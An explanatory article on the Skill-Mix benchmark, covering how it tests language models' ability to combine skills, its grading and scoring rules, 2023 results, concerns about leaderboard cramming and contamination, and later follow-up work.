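# Skill-Mix tests and whether fine-tuning on combined skills carries over to unseen combinations

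## What does it mean for a language model to combine skills?

Skill-Mix tests how well language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, combine familiar skills. A skill is a named way of using language or reasoning that a short text can illustrate, such as metaphor or modus ponens, the argument form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". The tester draws a few skills at random from one list and a topic from another, then asks the model for a few sentences on that topic that show all the skills. *SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) gave two small models further training, known as fine-tuning, on texts that combine two or three skills. They then measured whether the models improved on combinations that those texts left out.

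One request in Yu and colleagues' paper is for at most three sentences about duelling that use four skills: self-serving bias (taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure), metaphor, statistical syllogism (reasoning from most members of a group to one member) and common-knowledge physics. GPT-4, the strongest model in their test, wrote a boast in which the speaker calls the fight a dance with steel and his victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground". He says he must be nimble because most duellists of his reputation are, and he blames the uneven battlefield if he loses. The answer was one sentence too long, but GPT-4 corrected this when asked to check.

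That boast is an example of simultaneous composition, in which no skill depends on the result of another. The hard part is finding a single small situation where all four skills fit. In sequential composition, the result of one skill becomes the input to the next, as in a calculation with several steps. Hard mathematics problems, the opening example in Zhao and colleagues' paper, usually need both kinds, but the paper's experiments cover only simultaneous composition. The number of skills that one text must show together is called k, so the duelling request is an instance of Skill-Mix(4).

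### How a model learns, and how researchers test it

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, by computing a probability for every possible token given the text so far. It learns from a training corpus, which is mostly text from the web. The corpus for LLaMA-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, contained two trillion tokens. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the tokens that come next in the corpus more probable.

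A model that has only had this pre-training continues text, which is different from doing what someone asks. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which trains the model further on requests paired with suitable replies. Yu and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models because a Skill-Mix question is a request. Instruction tuning is one form of fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training on chosen texts. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 13,957 short texts written by GPT-4.

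A good score on the training material proves little, because the model may have memorised it, so researchers use a held-out test, on material kept out of training. Compositional generalisation is the capacity to combine learned skills in ways that did not occur in training. For example, someone who can write a metaphor and build a syllogism should be able to write a syllogism that contains a metaphor without a lesson on that pair. To test a model for this capacity, researchers have to hold back combinations of skills while keeping the separate skills in the training material.

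### Counting the combinations

From a list of N skills, the number of different sets of k skills is

$$\binom{N}{k} = \frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}$$

and it grows roughly as the k-th power of N. Yu and colleagues used 101 skills and 100 topics, which gives these totals:

| Skills per text (k) | Sets of skills | Sets of skills × 100 topics |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,050 | 505,000 |
| 3 | 166,650 | 16,665,000 |
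| 4 | 4,082,925 | 408,292,500 |
| 5 | 79,208,745 | 7,920,874,500 |

No fine-tuning set comes close to covering all the combinations counted in the lower rows. Zhao and colleagues built their multi-skill texts from 53 of the skills. Those skills allow 23,426 triples, but there were only 3,603 three-skill texts, so more than four fifths of the possible triples never occurred. The same skills allow only 1,378 pairs, and the 6,277 two-skill texts probably included nearly all of them.

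A pre-training corpus can have more sentences than there are combinations of skills and topics and still not contain every combination. Yu and colleagues estimate that RedPajama, an open corpus of web text, has up to about 50 billion sentences, enough to include an example of each of the 7.9 billion combinations of five skills and a topic. But most sentences are not about any of the chosen topics (the word "sushi" accounts for about one word in ten million in Google's counts of printed text), and few sentences on those topics contain a red herring, let alone four more skills from the list. The number of combinations a corpus contains depends on how often each skill appears and whether skills appear independently of one another.

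### Leaked questions

Growing distrust of fixed questions was one reason for drawing questions at random. A benchmark, the usual tool for comparing models, is a list of questions with known answers, and once the list is public it tends to end up in training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how this happens: web scrapers collect the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials repeat the problems, fine-tuning sets include similar questions, and some developers add test items on purpose to raise their scores. Deleting exact copies is not enough, because a paraphrase can preserve a problem's structure.

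Yu and colleagues called the deliberate variant "cramming for the leaderboard", and the general problem has become worse since they wrote. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a coding benchmark the company published only in August 2024 as "increasingly contaminated" and recommends another. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) attributes the short life of new benchmarks partly to how quickly people copy them across repositories and forums. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. After seeing a few items from a test, some public models wrote out other items from the same test, including the answer options and reference answers.

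Skill-Mix has no fixed list of questions that could leak. The tester generates each question on the spot, and there are billions of possible answers, too many to memorise. The lists of skills and topics are more vulnerable. Yu and colleagues released only ten skills and ten topics, but they noted that a modest collection of random questions would reveal the rest (for lists of about a hundred entries, some hundreds of questions should be enough). They also mentioned early signs that fine-tuning on model-written answers raises Skill-Mix scores somewhat. Zhao and colleagues later did, deliberately and openly, something close to what the test's designers had tried to guard against. Whether the resulting gains reflect cramming for the test or a broader ability depends on what they kept out of the fine-tuning texts.

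### The dispute over stochastic parrots

Yu and colleagues also wanted evidence on whether models produce anything new. The dominant phrase in this dispute, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique by Bender, Gebru and colleagues of the race towards ever larger models. They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, guided by probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". They argued that people who talk to each other have intentions, share common ground and keep some picture of the other's state of mind. In their view, a model cannot have acquired any of this because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and readers who find meaning in its output are supplying it themselves.

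In later debate, the phrase took on a simpler meaning. In the talk *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, Arora (2023) explained it as the view that AI systems just repeat what they have seen in training. To make this measurable, Yu and colleagues count a model as going beyond parroting if it correctly uses combinations of skills and topic that were absent from its training corpus.

This is a reasonable thing to measure, but Bender and her co-authors had not denied it. Their objection never depended on word-for-word copying, so it would still apply even if GPT-4's duellist were entirely new. In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interviewer raised the point about novel output, and Bender replied that the word "stochastic" already covers it, because the model is "parroting things back, but not verbatim".

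Self-serving bias and statistical syllogism are patterns with no fixed wording, so a system that only rearranged familiar phrases would have trouble using both in a passage about a duel if they had never appeared together in its training data. Reliable success on new combinations would therefore be evidence against the view that models only rearrange familiar phrases. It would not settle the claim about communicative intent, since a text can look the same whether or not anyone meant something by it. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had a practical reason for wanting to resolve the disagreement about what models understand. According to Quanta Magazine, he told his colleague Andrew Ng that experts who differ on that question will not agree about the dangers of models either.

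### A prediction from theory

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect larger models to combine more skills at once. It assumes that an unknown process produces each passage of text by randomly picking k skills from a very long list and writing a passage that a reader can understand only by using those skills. It also assumes that multiple-choice questions can test this understanding, and that a model's errors on them closely track its excess loss, the part of its next-word error that a perfect predictor would avoid. Finally, it takes as given the scaling laws, which are empirical formulas for how prediction error falls as models and corpora grow. On a typical version, a tenfold increase in both roughly halves the excess loss. Under these assumptions, a model scaled up tenfold handles sets of twice as many skills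 about as well as the smaller model handled the original sets. In the paper's illustration, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is competent at single skills from a list of 10,000. After three tenfold increases, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens is competent at the majority of sets of eight skills, although its training data can contain only a tiny fraction of the 10^32 possible draws. The argument depends heavily on the assumption of randomness, and real writers do not choose their skills at random. The guarantee also covers only text like the training data and sets of no more than k skills, the number that a training passage already contains. It concerns answering questions about a passage, whereas Skill-Mix asks the model to write one.

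### Three ways for a combination to be new

Yu and colleagues presented Skill-Mix at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They asked how many skills existing models can combine, and whether the best models combine them in ways that their training data did not contain. GPT-4 sometimes combined five or six skills, while most other models struggled with three. This gap led Zhao and colleagues, in a NeurIPS paper the same year, to ask whether fine-tuning on suitable examples can teach a small model to combine skills when pre-training has not.

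A combination of skills can be new to different degrees. In the mildest case, each skill appears with others in the training texts, but the particular grouping being tested does not. For example, the training texts might pair metaphor with irony, and irony with hyperbole, while the tester asks for metaphor with hyperbole. Arora and Goyal's theory is about cases like this.

Combining a larger set of skills is harder. In this case, the practice texts combine at most three skills and the test requires four or five. Even a model that has seen every pair and triple must fit more skills into one short text, with one extra sentence allowed for each extra skill. Zhao and colleagues say any such success falls outside Arora and Goyal's theory, which covers combinations only up to the number of skills in a training passage.

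The third possibility is a set of skills that the model never practised in combination. To test it, Zhao and colleagues divided the 101 skills by category. A random division would have left closely related skills on both sides. They used the 53 literary and rhetorical skills in the two-skill and three-skill texts and left out the other 48, which came from areas such as logic, common sense and theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want). The models were still familiar with the held-out skills, since each has a Wikipedia entry or listing, and Zhao and colleagues included them in the one-skill texts so that the models would have seen each one. But no fine-tuning text showed two of them together, so a model that gets better at combining them cannot be recalling pairings from its practice. Zhao and colleagues infer a "meta-skill", a general ability to combine any skills, though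 a better grasp of the task's format would also carry over from one set of skills to another.

A combination of skills is new only relative to some body of text. Zhao and colleagues assembled their 13,957 fine-tuning texts, so they know exactly which combinations those texts leave out. They cannot know this about the pre-training data, because neither Meta nor Mistral AI, whose models they fine-tuned, released its corpus. If a model improves at combining five skills, its pre-training data may already have included passages that do so. Yu and colleagues' claim about GPT-4 concerns the pre-training corpus itself, so it has to rest on an estimate.

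## How does a Skill-Mix test work, from the random draw to the score?

The main evidence in both papers is the number of texts that earned full marks. How much that number means depends on the list of skills, the wording of the request, the marking scheme and the rule for combining several attempts at one question.

### The skills and topics

Yu and colleagues started with a longer list of skills from Wikipedia and from textbooks on logic, rhetoric, theory of mind and pragmatics (the study of how context affects what speakers mean). They kept only skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing and a definition an average college student could understand. They then removed skills that suit too few topics or combine badly with other skills.

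Pied piping, one of the rejected skills, is a pattern of English grammar. In "Which house did she buy?", "which" brings "house" with it to the front of the sentence. The pattern is so common that a model could produce it by accident and get credit for combining it with another skill. Another rejected skill, situational irony, such as a fire station burning down, combines poorly with other skills, probably because the writer has to build the whole situation around it. Yu and colleagues also dropped some skills that even a person would struggle to recognise in a text.

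They did not apply these rules very strictly. The full list, which Zhao and colleagues later printed, includes "subordinate clause" and "phrasal verb" (such as "run out of"), and a model could easily produce either by accident. Some entries also overlap. The list includes "fallacy" as well as more than a dozen specific fallacies, and a loaded question such as "Why are you lying to me?" always contains a presupposition, which is another listed skill. A random draw can therefore include two skills that a single phrase satisfies, earning two points, so questions with the same k can differ a good deal in difficulty.

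Yu and colleagues collected candidate topics from sources such as Reddit forums and kept 100, including beekeeping, knots and the Ottoman Empire. They chose topics whose names and synonyms together make up roughly one word in a million in Google's counts of printed text. Such topics are common enough for a model to know something about them, but rare enough that few training passages combine one of them with several of the skills.

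For each value of k, the tester draws a fixed number of random combinations, each with k skills and one topic. Yu and colleagues used 100 combinations with GPT-4 as the grader and 30 with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, the largest LLaMA-2 chat model. Chance can move a score by up to ten percentage points in either direction with 100 combinations, and by up to about 18 points with 30, so a small difference between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

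### The two-part request

The tester sends the student model two messages. In the first, the tester names the topic and the skills, gives a definition and an example of each skill, and asks for a "minimal natural piece of text" of up to a few lines. The model must label its text "Answer" and its reasoning "Explanation", so that a program can separate them and pass only the text to the grader. In the second message, the tester asks the model to look over its answer and improve it, so that it illustrates all the skills better and stays on topic. The new answer may have at most k − 1 sentences, so the model cannot give each skill its own sentence. Zhao and colleagues, who also test single skills, allow one sentence when k is 1.

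An exchange with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat illustrates the effect of the second message. The topic was sewing, and the two skills were emotional self-regulation and folk physics, an everyday sense of how objects behave. The model's first answer was three sentences about a frustrated speaker who wants to throw the sewing machine out of the window. The revised answer is a single sentence in which the speaker takes a deep breath before ripping out a seam for the fifth time. The self-regulation is much clearer, but the physics, already thin because it depended on the reader picturing the machine's fall, is now hard to find. The model's explanation still described both skills as present.

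Yu and colleagues tried more than eight versions of the request. In the first, they gave the sentence limit at the start and then asked the model to shorten its text, but the second answer was sometimes worse because the model had cut some of the skills. Removing the limit from the first message helped. A later change, which put more stress on improving the answer, raised GPT-4's performance but slightly lowered that of the LLaMA-2 models when k was above 2, so Yu and colleagues kept the older wording for the LLaMA-2 models on those questions. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4's wording for every model, which they give as one reason their starting score for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat differs from the one in the 2023 paper. Scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

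Yu and colleagues each answered six questions with k = 4 themselves, taking more than seven minutes per question on average to read the request and type an answer. They printed some of their answers next to GPT-4's but reported no human score. One of the human answers, about gardening, had to show emotional self-regulation, self-serving bias, statistical syllogism and the fallacy of accident, which means applying a rule of thumb to an exception. In it, a man waters his cacti daily because water is good for most plants, and blames outside factors when they rot. The fallacy and the bias are clear, but it is hard to see where anyone in the story regulates an emotion.

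### From points to a score

Each text can earn k + 3 points: one for each of the k skills, one for staying on topic, one for making sense and one for keeping to the sentence limit. The grader receives the question, the text and the skill definitions, and marks each item separately. The instructions describe the text as a student's answer because Yu and colleagues noticed some flattery from the grader when they attributed it to a professor. A short program adds up the marks because the graders made mistakes in addition. If the grader miscounts the sentences, the point for the sentence limit is based on the actual count.

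The grader marks every text three times, and a majority vote decides each point. Because each point is decided separately, a text can earn full marks even if it didn't get full marks in any single round. For example, it might lose the point for metaphor in one round, for topic in another and for making sense in the third, but still earn all three points by two votes to one. This is more lenient than requiring full marks in at least two of the three rounds.

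The papers turn the points into three main measures. Let A be the number of points for skills and B the number of points, out of three, for topic, sense and length.

- The full-mark rate counts a text as 1 if A + B = k + 3, and as 0 otherwise.
- The "Ratio of All Skills" counts a text as 1 if A = k and B is at least 2, so it forgives one fault in topic, sense or length.
- The skill fraction is A/k if B = 3, and 0 otherwise.

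The measures can rank the same texts quite differently, as these invented cases with k = 4 show:

| Text | Full marks | All skills | Skill fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four skills, no other fault | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three skills, no other fault | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Four skills, one sentence too many | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Four skills, too long and off topic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that always left out one of the four skills would have a skill fraction of 0.75 and a full-mark rate of zero, so a high skill fraction is weak evidence that a model can combine all its assigned skills. The full-mark rate measures this better, although losing a single doubtful point can turn a success into a failure.

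The student model answers each question three times from scratch. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the three texts usually differ. For each combination, the tester keeps the highest value of each measure among the three attempts, then averages these values over all the combinations to get the reported score. A full-mark rate based on 100 combinations therefore summarises 300 texts and 900 rounds of grading.

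### A worked example

Yu and colleagues illustrate the grading with an example modelled on a real GPT-4 answer. The request is for at most two sentences about sewing that show modus ponens, a red herring (an irrelevant point that draws attention away from a question) and a metaphor. The answer starts from the idea that needles might be "the keys to crafting melodies", in which case every perfect stitch would be a note in a symphony. It then remarks that, speaking of symphonies, the early bird's song sounds just like Mozart. In Yu and colleagues' simplified version of the grading, the marks are as follows:

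| Item | Points | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 0 | There is an "if P then Q", but the text never states P or concludes Q |
| Red herring | 1 | The birdsong leads away from the sewing |
| Metaphor | 1 | A stitch is a note in a symphony |
| On topic | 0.5 | Half of the text is about music and birds |
| Makes sense | 1 | The text is fanciful but readable |
| Length | 1 | It is a single sentence, and the limit is two |

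The total is 4.5 out of 6. If the vote confirmed these marks, the text would score 0 for full marks and 0 for all skills, since modus ponens is missing. It shows two of the three skills, but its skill fraction would also be 0 because it earned only half a point for topic. With the other half point, the skill fraction would be 0.67.

Modus ponens takes a lot of room because the writer has to spell out all three steps. An answer like this one should earn all six points: "If a seam puckers, the thread is too tight; this seam puckers, so the thread is too tight. You ask who set the machine, but have you seen the garden, which is a jungle by now?" The first sentence contains the whole argument. In the second, the speaker dodges a question by bringing up the garden, and calling it a jungle supplies the metaphor.

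### What the best of three does to a score

Keeping the best of three attempts raises the score. If a model has probability p of earning full marks on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^3$$

A model that succeeds 15% of the time when asked once (p = 0.15) would have a full-mark rate of 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. The relative boost is largest for weak models. A 5% chance nearly triples to 14%, while a 50% chance rises to 88%.

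Attempts at the same question are unlikely to be fully independent, because some combinations are much easier than others. In the extreme case, a model would always succeed on 39% of the combinations and always fail on the rest, so the extra attempts would make no difference. A reported rate of 39% is therefore compatible with any single-attempt rate between 15% and 39%, and the published averages do not show where in that range a model falls.

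Both papers apply the same rule to every model, so it gives no student model an obvious advantage over another. But a full-mark rate does not measure how often a single request will succeed, and the rule gives a lenient grader three chances to pass a text that should have failed.

### Two harder versions

Some models named a skill instead of showing it. When Tigerbot-70B-Chat had to combine five skills in a text about survivalism, its text called the wilderness "a metaphor for the challenges of life" and recommended "harnessing the power of folk physics". People who use folk physics in conversation do not normally name it. In the first harder version, a model therefore gets no point for a skill if its text contains the skill's name. Zhao and colleagues use this version throughout.

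The rule is sensible but a little crude, because some words on the list, such as "dilemma" and "paradox", are also ordinary English words. The examples in the list can also mislead a model. The example for spatial reasoning, about a key that fits into a box, contains the words "Using spatial reasoning", so a model that imitated it closely would lose the point.

The second harder version keeps that rule and also removes the 17 common skills, those that appear in at least 5% of sampled training text. To find them, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether three-sentence passages from the RedPajama corpus illustrated a given skill. They expected the test to become harder because, on Arora and Goyal's theory, models improve fastest on the skills that occur most often in their training data. Removing common skills also reduces some of the unevenness in the original list, since a skill that appears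 in one passage out of twenty is easy to use by accident. Yu and colleagues recommend this version for future use.

The 84 remaining skills still allow about 31 million sets of five, so the bigger concern is the number of questions behind each score. Yu and colleagues describe these results as the original ones restricted to combinations without common skills, which suggests that they filtered the existing answers rather than drawing new questions. If so, on average only about 39 of every 100 random sets of five skills would remain, and about 32 of every 100 sets of six. GPT-4's scores with five or six skills would then rest on a few dozen questions each.

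### Keeping the list secret

Yu and colleagues found early signs in a small experiment that training on model-written answers raises scores. They picked 50 skills and 50 topics at random, had GPT-4 write texts that combined two of the skills, and kept 878 that earned full marks. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the smallest chat model in its family, on these texts. Its full-mark rate on Skill-Mix(2) rose from 5% to 31%, slightly above the 28% of the family's 70-billion-parameter model, which is ten times its size. They also noticed that the fine-tuned model had become somewhat worse at ordinary chat.

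Because of this result, they released only a tenth of the list. To check whether that tenth was representative, they ran four models on it alone and described the scores as very close to those on the full list. That is broadly true of the three LLaMA-2 models, but GPT-4 earned full marks with five skills 13% of the time on the released items and 36% of the time on the full list. The check probably used few questions, so chance may explain part of the gap, but the released items may also be harder than average.

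Yu and colleagues did not expect one secret list to keep working indefinitely. They proposed that independent research groups each build their own version of the test with different skills and topics, perhaps for a specialized field such as coding, economics or law. Each group would publish a random tenth of its skills and topics so outsiders could see what the test covers, and keep the rest secret. If people trusted these groups, the test results could inform policy discussions about AI.

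Yu and colleagues kept their list of skills from the public, but they could not keep it from OpenAI, whose models they were ranking. Every question contains the names and definitions of the skills, so they had to send this material to OpenAI to test GPT-4 or use it as a grader.

Zhao and colleagues, including four of the six people behind the original test, ended the secrecy altogether in 2024 by publishing every skill with its definition and example, all the topics, and the prompts for writing and grading. Readers can therefore check which skills the models were fine-tuned on. The paper's text gives a total of 101 skills, 53 for training and 48 held out, but its tables list 104, with 59 for training and 45 held out. Five entries in the training table are biases labelled as reasoning, a category that the text assigns to the held-out skills. It is therefore unclear whether a few of the skills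 were used in training or held out.

A good score on the original skill list could simply reflect practice if the model was trained after the list was published. Developers can produce practice texts for the whole list, and web scraping may accidentally add the printed tables to the training data. Publication does not affect the 2023 scores, which came from models that already existed. It also does not undermine Zhao and colleagues' experiment, since their starting models predate the printed list and they chose the fine-tuning texts themselves. To test a current model, an evaluator can reuse the prompts and the marking scheme but needs a new list of skills.

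## How well have models done on Skill-Mix?

In 2023, GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model on Skill-Mix. Yu and colleagues tested ten models with GPT-4 as the grader, and the table shows how often the five from OpenAI and Meta earned full marks. Each cell gives the rate on the ordinary test, then the rate on the hardest version, which leaves out the 17 common skills and gives no point for a skill if the text mentions it by name.

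| Student model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .94 / .95 | .68 / .66 | .52 / .48 | .36 / .12 | .29 / .08 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | .53 / .40 | .20 / .04 | .08 / .00 | .04 / .00 | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | .28 / .22 | .02 / .00 | .00 / .00 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | .22 / .06 | .05 / .00 | .02 / .00 | – | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | .05 / .03 | .00 / .00 | .00 / .00 | – | – |

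The dashes mark tests that Yu and colleagues skipped. They tested every model with up to four skills, and with more only if its full-mark rate was still at least 5%.

With up to four skills, GPT-4 did about equally well on both versions, but with five it did much worse on the hardest version. At five skills, the rule against naming skills lowered its success rate from .36 to .24, and removing the common skills lowered it again to .12. That last figure is probably based on about 39 combinations, or roughly five successes, so the true rate could be between about 5% and 25%. Still, the fall from .48 with four skills is too large to be explained by chance.

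GPT-3.5-turbo depended much more on naming the skills. With four skills, its full-mark rate was .08 on the ordinary test and .01 when texts lost a point for naming a skill, so most of its few successful texts named at least one of the skills they were supposed to show.

### How far the drop-off moved with size

Yu and colleagues use the term "saturation point" for the number of skills at which a model's score drops off. They put it at two skills for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 7 billion parameters, and at three for both the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. A tenfold increase in size therefore raised the saturation point by one skill.

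They also write that, for any given k and measure, the larger LLaMA-2 models scored better, but there are exceptions on the ordinary test. With three skills, the 13B model earned full marks on 5% of combinations and the 70B model on 2%. With two skills, the 13B model scored 35% and the 70B model 28% on the measure that forgives one fault in topic, sense or length. Differences that small could easily be chance, and they disappear when answers lose a point for naming a skill, because the 13B model named skills more often. The skill fraction, which gives credit for showing only some of the skills, shows the benefit of size more clearly. With three skills, it was .25, .37 and .46 for the three models, from smallest to largest.

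As Yu and colleagues point out, these results match the direction of the effect predicted by Arora and Goyal's theory, but they are a poor test of its rate. The theory predicts that k doubles when the model and its training data both grow tenfold, but the three LLaMA-2 models were trained on the same data. Where scores drop off also depends on the grader. With LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, which grades more generously than GPT-4, the drop-off usually comes one or two skills later. Size did not reliably predict scores across model families. Falcon-180B-Chat, from the Falcon series of open models, scored lower than Xwin-LM-70B, a model built on LLaMA-2, at every k on which both were tested.

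### Why full marks fall so quickly

Part of the steep fall comes from the scoring rule. Between two skills and six, GPT-4's full-mark rate fell from .94 to .29, but its skill fraction only slipped from .96 to .84. A text has to get everything right to earn full marks, so small chances of failure multiply. If GPT-4 had an independent 86% chance of showing each skill, its chance of showing five would be 0.86⁵, or about 47%. The table makes the same comparison for each k:

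| k | Skill fraction | Skill fraction to the power k | Actual full-mark rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .96 | .92 | .94 |
| 3 | .88 | .68 | .68 |
| 4 | .88 | .60 | .52 |
| 5 | .86 | .47 | .36 |
| 6 | .84 | .35 | .29 |

The match is fairly good for such a crude model, but the comparison is rough. The skill fraction is the best result from three attempts and drops to zero if the text fails on topic, sense or length, so it is not really the chance of showing one skill. If GPT-4 instead had a 70% chance of showing each of five skills on each attempt and never failed on anything else, its best of three attempts would have an average skill fraction of about .86, as observed, and a full-mark rate of about .42. With 100 combinations, chance alone could explain the remaining gap between .42 and the actual .36.

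The skills also probably aren't independent. Five skills have to share four sentences, so one that takes up a lot of room leaves less for the others. Some skills are also much harder than others.

The published averages also reveal how badly GPT-4 failed when it failed, and this calculation does not need independence. A combination has a skill fraction of 1 exactly when it earns full marks. With five skills, 36% of the combinations therefore contributed a 1 to the average, and the other 64% contributed some average value x:

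$$0.86 = 0.36 \times 1 + 0.64\,x, \qquad x \approx 0.78$$

GPT-4 and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat both have low full-mark rates at some k, but GPT-4 came much closer to full marks. Its skill fraction of .78 with five skills means that it got credit for an average of 3.9 of them, so when it missed full marks, its best attempt was usually only one skill short. It averaged 3.0 skills out of four and 4.6 out of six. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat never earned full marks with four skills, and its skill fraction of .44 means that it got credit for an average of 1.8 of them, less than half.

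### Were some models cramming for the leaderboard?

Several open models ranked high on public leaderboards in 2023 but scored poorly on Skill-Mix. Yu and colleagues took this as evidence of "cramming", meaning that developers had trained their models on material resembling the leaderboard tests, at the expense of general language ability. The evidence is indirect because they compared rankings and did not look for leaked questions in the training data.

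One of the rankings, the Open LLM Leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, used four sets of questions on knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Another, AlpacaEval, measures how often GPT-4 judges a model's answer to be better than one from DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model. The table compares some of the claims made for these models with their full-mark rates on the ordinary version of Skill-Mix. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, the usual point of comparison, scored .28, .02 and .00.

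| Student model | Result elsewhere | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B-Chat | Above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on the Open LLM Leaderboard | .27 | .00 | .03 |
| Tigerbot-70B-Chat | Above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on the Open LLM Leaderboard | .06 | .00 | .01 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | Above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on tests of knowledge, code and school mathematics | .16 | .02 | .01 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Above LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability | .05 | .00 | .00 |
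| Xwin-LM-70B | Just above GPT-4 on AlpacaEval | .42 | .22 | .09 |

The evidence against Falcon is the weakest. Yu and colleagues tested it on only 30 combinations because of its size. Its score of .27 with two skills is 8 successes out of 30, which is compatible with a true rate from 14% to 44%. With four skills, it beat LLaMA-2-70B-Chat by one combination. Falcon did much worse than LLaMA-2-70B-Chat when that model did the grading, but its grading is biased towards its own family. These results suggest that Falcon was no better than a model less than half its size, which is disappointing, but they do not show that it was worse.

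Falcon also had trouble with the answer format. For example, it sometimes left the space after the "Answer" label empty and put its text after the explanation, so the grader received nothing to mark. Yu and colleagues describe such failures as rare but do not count them, so readers cannot tell how many points Falcon lost this way.

Much of Tigerbot's low score came from breaking the other rules of the task. When one fault in topic, sense or length was allowed, Tigerbot succeeded on 29% of two-skill combinations and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on 28%. With three skills, Tigerbot led by 10% to 5%. One of its failed texts, about rebel soldiers planning an ambush, has three sentences where the limit was two. Tigerbot also named skills often. When a point was deducted for this, its two-skill rate fell from 29% to 14%, while LLaMA-2-70B-Chat's fell only from 28% to 25%. Cramming might make a model worse at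 following instructions, so these results don't rule out cramming by Tigerbot's developers, but they do make its full-mark rate a poor measure of whether it could combine skills.

The prompt wording may have helped some models too, since Yu and colleagues adjusted it to suit GPT-4 and the LLaMA-2 models but mention no such adjustment for Falcon, Tigerbot, Qwen or Mistral. With two skills, however, every model got the same wording, and most of the visible differences appear there. Qwen's deficit on two skills, .16 against .28, is barely larger than chance would explain. But the tests on which Qwen had done well cover quite different abilities. A small model can be good at arithmetic and code and still struggle to fit two rhetorical devices into one sentence, even if nobody trained it specifically to do well on those tests.

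Mistral scores .05 on the ordinary test, against .22 for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. On the hardest version the gap narrows to .02 against .06, a difference of a few texts.

Xwin-LM is a different case, because it did better on Skill-Mix than LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. The complaint is only that it scored far below GPT-4 on Skill-Mix after narrowly beating it on AlpacaEval. Yu and colleagues offer a good explanation: AlpacaEval had become too easy. Within about six months of its launch, even models with 13 billion parameters were beating DaVinci003 more than 90% of the time, and small differences near the top of a scale mean little. Xwin-LM also sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, which led Yu and colleagues to suspect that its developers had fine-tuned it on OpenAI models' answers. If so, a GPT-4 judge may have rated it higher for its style.

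Leaderboard rank was clearly a bad predictor of Skill-Mix scores in 2023. One possible reason is cramming, meaning that models were trained to do well on the leaderboard. But the mismatch could also come from a small sample, broken formatting, a saturated leaderboard or a real difference between the abilities the two tests measure.

### Newer language models

Nobody appears to have published Skill-Mix scores for the frontier models of 2025 or 2026. The code that Yu and colleagues released has built-in settings only for the ten models from 2023. To join their leaderboard, a developer has to give them access to the model's weights, which companies with closed models are unlikely to do. The scores above therefore cover only models from 2023, and GPT-4's .36 with five skills is not an estimate of what a chatbot can do now.

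Researchers still use the test on small models. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), a paper on teaching models one skill at a time, applied it to Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, with GPT-5 as the grader. From the ten public skills, the paper picked two on which this model did badly, modus ponens and statistical syllogism.

The closest recent evidence on stronger models comes from *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026), which tested eight commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered questions that needed one skill, then the same kind of question inside a long task that mixed several. All eight were less accurate in the mixed tasks, by 4% to 10%, with the largest losses on planning. The biggest models lost a few points, while smaller ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 lost more.

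This test differs from Skill-Mix because its questions have correct answers and belong to long chains of reasoning, which makes it closer to sequential composition than to fitting several skills into one short text. The reported losses are also averages over questions, so they are more like a fall in the skill fraction than a fall in the full-mark rate. The chance of getting every part of a long task right would drop by more. Still, the small losses make it likely that the strongest models would now do much better on Skill-Mix than GPT-4 did in 2023, though measuring by how much would take a new run.

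### The same design for images

Two of the researchers behind Skill-Mix helped adapt its design to models that generate images from text. *ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the skills with 96 visual concepts in eight categories: objects, colours, numbers, shapes, sizes, textures, styles and spatial relationships. Each question combines one random object with k more concepts, so a ConceptMix(5) question has six concepts in total. With k up to seven, about 145 billion combinations are possible.

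GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can also read images, turns the concepts into a description. It rejects impossible requests, such as a triangular person, but keeps merely odd ones, such as a horse made of glass. After the image model draws the picture, GPT-4o answers one yes-or-no question about each concept. One ConceptMix(5) description, for example, is of a tiny elephant to the left of a tiny white broccoli. GPT-4o failed the picture from DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image model, because the broccoli was neither white nor tiny, but three of the five people who saw the picture thought it matched the description.

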